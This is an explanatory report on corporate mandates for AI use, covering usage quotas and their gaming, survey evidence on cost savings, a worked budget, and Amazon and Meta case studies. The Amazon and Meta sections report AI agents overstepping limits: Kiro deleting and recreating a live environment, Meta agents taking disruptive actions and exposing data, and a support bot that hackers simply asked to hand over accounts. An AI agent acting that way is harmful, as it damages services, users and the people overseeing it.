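The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

The study covers public code, which leaves out most software that firms build for themselves, and it is not about mandates. A count of releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more. The bottlenecks could ease as AI gets better at reviewing and testing. But if human review limits how much software gets finished, a manager who wants more finished software should set targets for review as well as for writing code, or pay for more review.

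### Why pressure can slow learning

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, describe a "productivity pressure paradox". Managers often assume that access to AI makes developers faster right away, so they expect more from them and deadlines tighten. Developers then have no time to learn to use the tools well, and they go back to the methods they know. The gains fail to appear, which can lead to more pressure.

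The idea comes from interviews with 54 developers in 27 teams at a large software company that was openly committed to AI. The researchers chose two people from each team who had similar rank, the same manager and the same programming language. Over about eight weeks, the frequent users typically used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, on 33 days and the infrequent users on five or six. One developer said they had to give up productivity to learn the prompting skills that would improve it, and called this a "chicken or egg problem".

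Training did not always help. One developer had ten or more meetings about AI on the calendar in some weeks and did not feel like going to any of them. Developers got more from watching a colleague use the tool on a task their team often did. This may partly explain why Bick and colleagues found that training did not predict AI use.

The paired design also complicates the argument, because both people in each pair worked under the same manager and one of them still found a way to learn. Some frequent users set aside a day for it. Pressure therefore seems to hold back some people much more than others, and interviews cannot measure how much it reduces output. The participants were volunteers, and several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

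The company that doubled its output fits the idea fairly well, though, because it combined a demanding target with a long deadline and unlimited use of the tools. In a month-by-month analysis with looser controls for company-wide changes, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and 1.99 times after nine. A manager who expected output to double within a quarter would have decided that the programme had failed.

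### Filling the quota

A target is much easier to game when it counts the use of AI instead of the work AI produces. The best measurements come from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search internal documents. By the end of the month only 14.8 per cent had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning, and repeat offenders were fined about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

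The order got people to try the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had used it at least once. But the researchers could read every query, and much of the use did not seem genuine. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Activity surged in the last days of the month. About 31 per cent of queries either repeated one the same person had sent earlier that month or had nothing to do with work.

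Staff complained that 200 was too many, and in July headquarters halved the target. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as an instruction and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later, and fifteen were still enforcing the old target in December. This let the researchers compare similar branches under different targets.

The lower target cut queries by about 30 per cent. Repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90 per cent of the fall, and the number of useful ones barely changed. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent, perhaps because they spent less time inventing questions. The sales figures come from only eight branches, although leaving out any one of them made little difference. Every branch began with a target, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one. On this evidence, a firm that wants people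 to try a tool can reasonably set a target, but should keep it low and read a sample of what people submit.

Evidence about token targets is less systematic. Futurism relays a Financial Times report in which Amazon employees said colleagues were automating personal tasks to raise their token counts, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one said. Amazon replied that thousands of its employees automate repetitive tasks every day, and that it is committed to deploying AI safely and responsibly. Anonymous accounts cannot establish how common the practice was, but after staff gamed an internal leaderboard that ranked AI use, Amazon shut it down, according to Human Resources Director's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption*.

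Firms are also reconsidering because of cost, since they pay for wasted tokens as well as useful ones. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that incentives were changing as the bills arrived. Fortune (2026) describes one executive's view that token spending soared and then plunged within a month, and that the real problem was people not knowing how to use tokens efficiently. If so, cutting budgets will reduce waste but do little to teach people to use tokens well.

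Some firms avoid individual targets or compulsory tracking. The technology chief who wanted twice as many pull requests set the target as an average for the whole engineering organisation. The company that Miller and colleagues studied collects data on individual use, but lets developers switch the collection off at any time. Managers who ask staff instead of measuring them have a different problem. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them.

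Using an agent just to meet a target could do more than waste money. An engineer who is below her monthly token target has a reason to give an agent work that nobody needs. Repeating a question to a chat assistant costs very little and changes nothing, but an agent may have all the access of her own login and could change anything she can.

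## How well do the cost-saving arguments hold up?

Managers usually justify mandates by the money they expect agents to save. Some firms seem to spend less on staff because of AI. But at the start of 2026, most executives had seen no effect from AI on their firm's jobs or productivity. Many firms had cut jobs or hiring before they had evidence that AI could do the work. In the one survey that compares returns from automation with staff cuts, firms with high returns were about as likely to have cut staff as firms with low returns.

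### The argument and its premises

The strongest form of the cost-saving argument is that an agent costs a fraction of a salary, works at any hour and improves with each new model. A firm that uses agents for work its employees now do can cut its costs, then lower its prices or invest more than its rivals. Rivals that wait keep paying the higher wage bill and will have less experience with agents when they start using them.

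The payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in 2026. In August its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the company was developing and shipping products faster and that other businesses could do the same, as Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

The argument needs four premises to be true:

- Agents can do a large share of someone's work to an acceptable standard.
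- The firm then spends less on staff, because it cuts posts or leaves them empty.
- Fees, review and failures cost less than the wages saved.
- Rivals cannot quickly copy the saving.

Dorsey's own version of the argument is hard to reconcile with the need for a lasting lead. If any business can copy Block, competition will probably force firms to pass much of the saving on to customers, and it is uncertain how long an early mover would stay ahead.

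### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the careful surveys. It covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. A university ran the Australian survey and central banks ran the other three. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone to confirm who they are and don't pay them, which should keep out many of the impostors who answer paid online surveys.

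Executives chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5 per cent to a rise of more than 5 per cent. More than 90 per cent said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the past three years, and 89 per cent said it had not changed sales per employee. Counting small effects as 2.5 per cent and large ones as 7.5 per cent, the researchers calculated an average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent. Dividing that gain among only the one firm in nine that reported any effect gives about 2.6 per cent each, which is useful but far less than a firm would need to halve a team.

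The same executives expected larger effects from AI over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent and jobs falling by 0.7 per cent. About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast probably deserves more weight, though employees may know better which tasks AI can handle.

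Executives' forecasts of job cuts have been too high before. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14 per cent reported a reduction and 39 per cent expected one in the year ahead.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) do find productivity gains from AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. In late 2025 they surveyed 734 financial executives at American firms about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue gives the approximate change in revenue per worker. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 2 per cent and cut its staff by 1 per cent, revenue per worker rose by about 3 per cent. On this measure, AI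 raised productivity by 0.6 per cent in 2025, and the executives' answers implied a further 1.8 per cent in 2026.

### Why the two surveys differ

The results are closer than they look because the 0.6 per cent is an average, which can be positive even when nine in ten firms saw no effect. But 0.6 per cent in one year is still about twice 0.29 per cent over three years.

Part of the difference probably comes from the answer scales. Yotzov and colleagues counted their top answer as 7.5 per cent. Baslandze and colleagues offered a higher top answer, for changes of more than 10 per cent, and counted it as roughly 15 per cent, so each executive who chose it adds twice as much to their average. Baslandze and colleagues also left out anyone who answered "not sure", and people who cannot tell whether AI helped have probably not seen much of an effect. The samples differ too, since the smaller survey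 covers only American firms and recruited some respondents through a professional body and a university's alumni.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about output per worker, the average gain reported for 2025 was 1.7 per cent at small firms and 2.1 per cent at large ones, about three times the gain implied by their answers on revenue and employment. The researchers think that better work takes time to turn into revenue. That would fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that developers write far more code but release only slightly more software. However, the numbers would look the same if executives overestimated how much AI helps, and the researchers accept that optimism may bias the answers.

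Neither survey measures whether agents save money. Revenue per worker goes up whenever a firm replaces an employee with software, even if the software costs more than the employee did. The closest to a test of profit is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Only 37 per cent said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations now used AI widely. But around four in ten respondents whose firms used AI in supply chains, service operations or manufacturing said it had cut costs in those departments. McKinsey sells advice on this problem, but it seems unlikely to have invented a flat result.

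Cost-cutting was rarely the obvious reason for the gains that firms did make. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that invested in AI mainly to develop or improve products expected a productivity gain in 2026 about 1.2 percentage points larger than other AI investors did. For firms that wanted to reduce labour costs, the difference was 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour savings mattered somewhat more at large firms. These correlations between motives and expectations cannot show that cutting costs fails, but they give little support to managers who treat it as the main route to a return.

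Agents have improved a great deal since late 2025, when most of these executives answered, and later surveys may find larger effects.

### Cutting jobs in advance

Many firms have already acted on the savings they expect from AI. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who run an advisory firm called the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Their Harvard Business Review article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), reports that only 2 per cent of organisations had made large staff cuts because of AI they were already using, while nearly 90 per cent had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains.

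The Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), expresses this as a ratio. Thirty times 2 per cent is 60 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure seems to include firms that only slowed or stopped hiring. The ratio may overstate the difference, because the 2 per cent counts only large cuts and the release does not restrict the other group to large cuts. The report also recommends more training, which the institute's partner, Scaled Agile, sells. Still, a hiring freeze made before AI has proved its value is much easier to undo than a layoff, and the survey suggests that many firms chose the freeze.

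Some of these firms may have wanted to cut jobs anyway. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made without it. Altman sells AI and has reasons to play down the jobs it destroys, but his point makes it hard to use any count of "AI layoffs" as evidence of what AI can do.

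### Do the cuts bring returns?

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 350 executives at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using agents or other automation. About 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. Firms with high returns from the technology reported reductions at nearly the same rate as firms with modest or negative returns. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that workforce reductions may free up budget but do not produce returns.

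The survey shows that a layoff is poor evidence that a firm's agents are working, but it does not rule out a real saving. If four in five of the 350 firms cut staff, only about 70 did not, which leaves a small group for comparison. A firm that cut 1 per cent of its staff also counts the same as one that cut 15 per cent, the range that CIO (2026) gives for the average reduction. Firms with failing products may cut staff because they are short of money, and firms whose agents work very well may grow and need more people. Either pattern would hide a saving from agents.

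Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, goes further and argues that the layoffs themselves destroy the gains. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and fear for jobs was by far the most negative theme. Employees felt much more negative about AI after their company announced layoffs due to AI. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive.

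Sentiment drops after layoffs are announced, which is fairly good evidence that layoffs damage it. The evidence that lower sentiment reduces productivity is weaker. A bad tool could cause both complaints and lower productivity, even if the complaints had no effect on productivity. A study could separate these explanations by following similar branches of one firm that cut staff at different times, much as Gong and colleagues did with query quotas.

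Ma's results also offer little evidence that early movers gain. Share prices moved by close to zero on average when companies announced AI layoffs, with a few exceptions such as Block, whose shares jumped. If investors believed that these cuts gave firms a lasting lead, prices should have risen, unless the market had already expected the news. The weak response also counts against a common explanation for hasty cuts, made in the Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026), that markets rewarded visible cuts at once while quality problems surfaced several quarters later. The delay in quality problems is plausible, but Ma did not find a reliable market reward.

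### Which savings lasted?

HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that 32 per cent of organisations that cut jobs to save money through AI later had to rehire. The figure comes from a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. It could include firms that cut a hundred posts and refilled only five, so it is little help in judging how much of the saving firms kept.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known firm said to have reversed course on AI. It cut staff and paused hiring in 2024, moved customer service to an AI agent, and later brought human service back. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, denies that this was a retreat and told an interviewer quoted by OODA Loop that the AI programme was accelerating. In November 2025 he said the agent did the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according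 to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). CX Dive reports that by early 2026 the AI was answering the easy questions, while Klarna recruited some of its human agents from its customers.

Klarna's smaller workforce has lasted longer than its all-AI customer service. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the company's headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Klarna did this by not replacing people who left. About 20 per cent leave each year, according to Fortune (2026), and at that rate a firm that hires nobody halves in roughly three years. But Klarna also raised average pay by nearly 60 per cent. If that increase held across the whole payroll, 53 per cent of the staff at 1.6 times the pay would cost about 84 per cent of the old pay bill, a saving of only about a sixth.

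Klarna's accounts are inconclusive about cost savings. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $1.01 billion and its loss shrank, but it missed profit forecasts, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

Block looks like a stronger case for the cost-saving argument. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Block cut more than 40 per cent of its staff, and that in the third quarter its product development spending fell by 11 per cent while gross profit rose by 22 per cent. The article presents these figures as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff.

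The profit has simpler explanations. Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs, which exclude most engineers' and managers' salaries, so cutting those salaries barely affects it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 92 per cent rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's consumer finance app. Lending has its own risks, and Shaju and Srivastava (2026) report in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that Block's losses on loans and other receivables rose by 65.6 per cent to $601.7 million.

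Product development spending did fall, by about $79 million a quarter. But the restructuring cost about $495 million, which would take more than six quarters to recover from that saving alone, though the cuts presumably saved money elsewhere too. It is also unclear how much of the saving depends on AI. In December Dorsey attributed the cuts to a chain of command that slowed down information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), and a firm can remove layers of managers without using AI agents.

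The two companies took different risks. Klarna cut staff gradually, so it needed little severance pay and could have started hiring again in any month when service got worse. Block got its savings sooner, but it had to pay severance up front and would find it much harder to rehire the people it let go.

### A worked budget

Suppose the invented online shop has ten engineers doing routine maintenance, and each costs $150,000 a year, or about $80 an hour. Their manager proposes that agents take over the work of four. The agents will make 6,000 changes a year, and an engineer will spend 15 minutes checking each one. One change in 1,000 will cause an incident that the four engineers would have avoided, costing an average of $30,000 in lost sales, refunds and repairs. The last column shows how much each assumption can change, with the others fixed, before the saving disappears.

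| Item | Assumption | Effect per year | No saving left if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 4 posts at $150,000 | +$600,000 | The firm removes fewer than 2.8 posts |
| Agent fees | $10,000 a month | −$120,000 | Fees reach $25,000 a month |
| Review | 1,500 hours at $80 | −$120,000 | Each check takes 37.5 minutes |
| Extra incidents | 6 at $30,000 | −$180,000 | 1 change in 500 causes an incident |
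| Net saving | | +$180,000 | |

It takes a smaller error in the number of posts than in fees or incidents to turn a saving into a loss, but the manager controls the number of posts and will know it within months. Fees can rise quickly, as they did at the company that doubled its pull requests, but the firm is billed monthly and can cap them. Nobody can know the incident rate in advance, however, and a short trial will not reveal it.

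A three-month trial would cover 1,500 changes. At one incident per 1,000 changes, the shop should expect 1.5 incidents. At one per 500, the rate that would wipe out the whole saving, it should expect three. If incidents happen independently, the chance of seeing no more than one is 56 per cent at the lower rate and still 20 per cent at the higher rate. Because the incident rate determines whether this plan saves or loses money, a trial with no more than one incident is weak evidence that it will save money.

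Shortening reviews can also lead to more incidents. Cutting each check from 15 minutes to five would save $80,000 a year, but if hurried reviewers then missed three more faults a year, those faults would cost $90,000.

The manager who proposed the plan will see few of these costs. The wages and the agent fees are in the engineering budget, so the manager can report a saving of $480,000. The six remaining engineers, whom the firm already pays, do the reviewing, so the 1,500 hours appear only as delays to their other work. Lost sales fall on the commercial team, refunds on customer service, and night-time repairs on whoever is on call. If one change in 400 caused an incident, the firm would lose $90,000 a year on the plan while the engineering budget still showed a saving of $480,000.

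Severance might not appear there either. Half a year's pay for four engineers is $300,000, which equals 20 months of the net saving in the table. The shop could avoid most of that cost by waiting for people to leave, as Klarna did, but it would then save money more slowly, which might be a problem for a manager with a deadline.

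## What happened when Amazon and Meta gave agents to their engineers?

Amazon and Meta both set targets for how much their engineers should use AI, and both had incidents involving agents. These are the two best-documented cases, with evidence from leaked documents, anonymous staff and the companies' own replies. Amazon tightened its reviews only after outages. At Meta, infrastructure teams raised concerns about reliability two months before a large layoff. Meta went ahead with that layoff but dropped its plans for a second one.

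### Amazon's target and the December outage

Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely. The figure comes from employees who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Anyone who finds the tools useful can easily meet a weekly target, so it mainly puts pressure on sceptics. Some of the employees interviewed doubted that AI could help with most of their work, given the risk of errors.

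Amazon also had a product to promote. It launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025 and sells monthly subscriptions to it, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo reports that Amazon advised its staff to use Kiro over outside tools such as Claude Code, which some engineers preferred. Amazon has a reason to play down any failure involving Kiro, because it would be bad publicity for the product.

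In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the agent Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the system runs in. Engineers often do this to a faulty test copy, but here it interrupted a live service for 13 hours. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Amazon publicly confirmed the interruption and called it brief, but did not say how long it lasted.

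Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They also said the engineers made the changes without a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon said the cause was "user error, not AI error". Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The company called AI's involvement a coincidence, since the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It also said the interruption was limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer enquiries.

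These accounts mostly agree on the facts. In both, an agent acted through an account with too many permissions, and narrower ones would probably have prevented the outage. They disagree about what to call the cause. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, is closer to Amazon's view. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (2026), he argues that an engineer who lets an agent run without limits is responsible for what it does, just as they would be for a bad change they typed themselves. But he adds that engineers are still learning how agents fail, and that companies like Amazon encourage them to use agents for as much work as possible.

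"User error" also doesn't explain why the role had such broad permissions or why nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review changes the process for everyone, so Amazon evidently thought both the process and the engineer's settings needed fixing. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

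Several employees described a second outage, and three of them said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then published a statement calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These replies could both be true if the second failure was in a system outside AWS. A second incident therefore probably happened, but it is unclear where it happened or how much it mattered.

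Even by the employees' account, Kiro did little damage in December. AWS had a much worse outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its older automation software.

A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said this about two months after the December outage, when hindsight would have made it look more predictable, and no public document shows that anyone objected beforehand. But even without a warning from an engineer, Amazon had good reason to expect Kiro to make mistakes in production. It already required a second approval for most changes of the kind Kiro made, to guard against human mistakes.

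### The briefing note of March 2026

The next dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, where an outage of about six hours in early March 2026 stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in a week, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

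Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, emailed staff that its availability had "not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other things. The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions of the note.

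Amazon responded with a public correction, and its spokespeople added details in replies to Fortune:

| Reported claim | Evidence for it | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a run of incidents | Internal briefing note | Only one of the incidents reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Internal briefing note | There is no such requirement, and Amazon introduced no new approval rules for engineers using AI |
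| Amazon called engineers to a meeting about the outages | Treadwell's internal email | The meeting was a routine weekly review |
| AWS was involved | Some press reports | The incidents affected only the retail store's systems |

Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

The two accounts in the first row conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon was counting incidents from about one week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. There could have been one AI-related incident that week and several more in the preceding months. The two versions also don't show why the text was deleted. A manager might have wanted to hide an embarrassing admission, or a reviewer might have removed a claim that the incidents did not support.

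Amazon accepts that AI was involved in only one incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user's error to spread further than it should have. The AI tool's advice led to the error, and weak limits turned the error into an outage. A count of failures caused by AI-written code would not include this incident, because the engineer made the change.

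The sign-off rule is the hardest claim to settle because an internal document contradicts an official denial. Treadwell may have proposed the rule without Amazon ever adopting it. But engineers working on the most important systems did get stricter reviews. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that requirement applied to all code, whether or not AI helped write it, Amazon could truthfully say it had no new approval rule for AI.

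Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in an internal memo that AI would let Amazon manage with fewer people, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture. None of the documents reported so far connects the layoffs to the outages, though requiring two reviews takes more of each engineer's time when there are fewer engineers.

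In mid-2026, Amazon still wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. But it began to pay more attention to "normalised deployments", a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Amazon said that the leaderboard it closed had been an unofficial project by some employees. The Miami Herald reports that Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", which fits poorly with a target that counts any use at all.

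### Meta's plan to hand work to agents

Meta's plans went much further. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed them in August 2026 in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, she drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people.

In January 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise the agents. Reuters based its account on an internal planning document and three people familiar with the project. Two of those people said executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60 per cent.

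Internal documents described two waves of restructuring, in May and November. One human-resources executive projected that the cuts would be at least as large as those three years earlier, when Meta shed about 25 per cent of its staff.

Meta confirmed the project, the two waves and the 60 per cent figure, so these facts are more certain than most leaked information. But it disputed their meaning, describing a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority work such as producing training data. It said the 60 per cent applied only to scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that it never intended to cut 60 per cent of the whole company. "Ultimately, we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," it said in a statement, adding that nobody had ever assumed it would.

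Much of the inspiration came from AI startups in Asia, which two Meta executives had visited the year before. An internal post called the AI-Native Playbook proposed replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five. Naomi Gleit, the head of product, told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had inspired some American teams, and that many of the ideas came from lower in the company. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of firms copying others that seem successful. In a September 2026 analysis in *The Pulse*, Orosz objects that those startups were small to begin with and grew slowly, whereas Meta wanted to shrink large teams within a year.

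Meta also set targets for individual use. According to leaked documents summarised in Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*, the company wanted 65 per cent of engineers to write more than 75 per cent of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. Particle.news is an aggregator, so this target is less certain than the figures Meta confirmed.

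A Meta engineering manager told Orosz that token use had become a data point in performance reviews. Low use made someone with poor results look worse, and very high use helped someone with excellent results. One employee built a leaderboard ranking staff by token use. Fortune (2026) reports more than 60 trillion tokens used in 30 days, an average of about 700 million for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 workers at the time. Much of that must have come from agents running for long periods, because nobody could type or read that much text in a month.

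### Warnings, a layoff and a revolt

Meta's infrastructure teams flagged signs of declining reliability in March, according to The Next Web. That month, an internal agent was also involved in a data exposure that Meta graded as severity 1, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). The OECD classifies incidents from press reports. In April, an internal post described unchecked agents performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

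If Meta's engineers were right in the April post, agents make some mistakes that people rarely would, and a company that plans only for human error will have too few limits in place. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake as Kiro is true of a single deletion, but it doesn't cover these other mistakes.

Meta's staff were by then worried about their jobs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026), Reuters had reported in mid-March that Meta planned to lay off up to 20 per cent of them, partly to offset spending on AI infrastructure. Meta then installed software on its American employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, to help train agents to use a computer as a person does. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which the chief technology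 officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against the tracking, according to *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (Paul, 2026). Some argued openly with executives about privacy. Others replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants because the reported layoffs were the elephant in the room, and the company had said nothing about them for more than a month. Staff also put up flyers in the offices.

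Many employees believed they were training their own replacements, and Meta's documents suggest they had good reason to. NDTV's *7,000 Staff To Shift To AI Roles As Meta Cuts Jobs* describes two of the new teams that received transferred staff. Both were building agents to do tasks that people at Meta did at the time.

On 18 May, Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, announced in a memo that 7,000 workers would move into AI jobs. She wrote that smaller teams would make the company more productive and the work "more rewarding", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Many staff spoke of being "drafted". An internal document shows that Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave on the night of 19 May. On 20 May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10 per cent of its workforce.

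The layoffs and transfers together displaced nearly a fifth of the staff. In June Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company had made mistakes (Dunham, 2026, *‘We’ve made mistakes’*), and Meta paused the tracking programme. In its half-yearly staff survey, favourable sentiment fell from 74 to 55 per cent. From Ma's research we would expect a fall after layoffs blamed on AI, but Meta's staff had also faced tracking and forced transfers, and we cannot separate their effects from the survey score alone. Twenty-six employees have since sued, alleging that Meta's AI systems targeted people on medical leave for layoffs. Meta says that people, not AI, decide its performance ratings and promotions.

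Meta also had trouble with customer-facing AI. In June, hackers used its new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on an account. The bot could apparently change who controlled an account without a reliable check on who was asking.

### How to read Meta's figures

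Reuters also obtained internal data on what the agents had achieved. In a June post, Bosworth wrote that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 per cent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 per cent, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70 per cent. Meta declined to comment on the figures.

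In the table, each measure equals 100 for the previous year. Each of the last three rows divides one measure by another, on the assumption that all the figures cover the same period.

| Measure | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code changes | 100 | 320 |
| User-facing changes | 100 | 136 |
| Major incidents | 100 | 140 |
| Time spent on incidents | 100 | 170 |
| Incidents per internal code change | 100 | 44 |
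| Incidents per user-facing change | 100 | 103 |
| Time per incident | 100 | 121 |

Incidents per code change fell by 56 per cent, but there were 40 per cent more major incidents, and each took about a fifth longer to deal with. A manager can therefore rightly say that each change is less risky, while an engineer on call can rightly say that there is more work in total. The same applies to the reverts at the company that doubled its pull requests.

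The rate of incidents per change can fall even if agents make nothing safer. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a year, ten of which cause incidents, and agents then add 2,200 small changes, four of which cause incidents. The rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.44 per cent, but the original changes are as risky as before and the company has four more incidents.

Incidents per user-facing change is probably the better measure of whether the agents were worth using, because new features are closer to what Meta wanted than internal code is. Incidents rose about as fast as features did, so this ratio stayed about the same. A manager could reasonably reply that better internal platforms may bring benefits later, but Meta would need to show that they did. Some firms avoid this argument after every outage by agreeing on an error budget, a limit on how much failure they will accept before they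 stop releasing changes.

The data have other limits. The 220 per cent figure covers only internal platforms and infrastructure, while some of the incidents may have started elsewhere. Agents may also not have caused all of the increase in incidents, which can rise when a company reports them more carefully or reorganises its teams. But the gap between code and features at Meta resembles the gap Demirer and colleagues found between commits and releases on GitHub. This similarity makes Meta's gap more likely to be real, though the two sets of figures measure different things.

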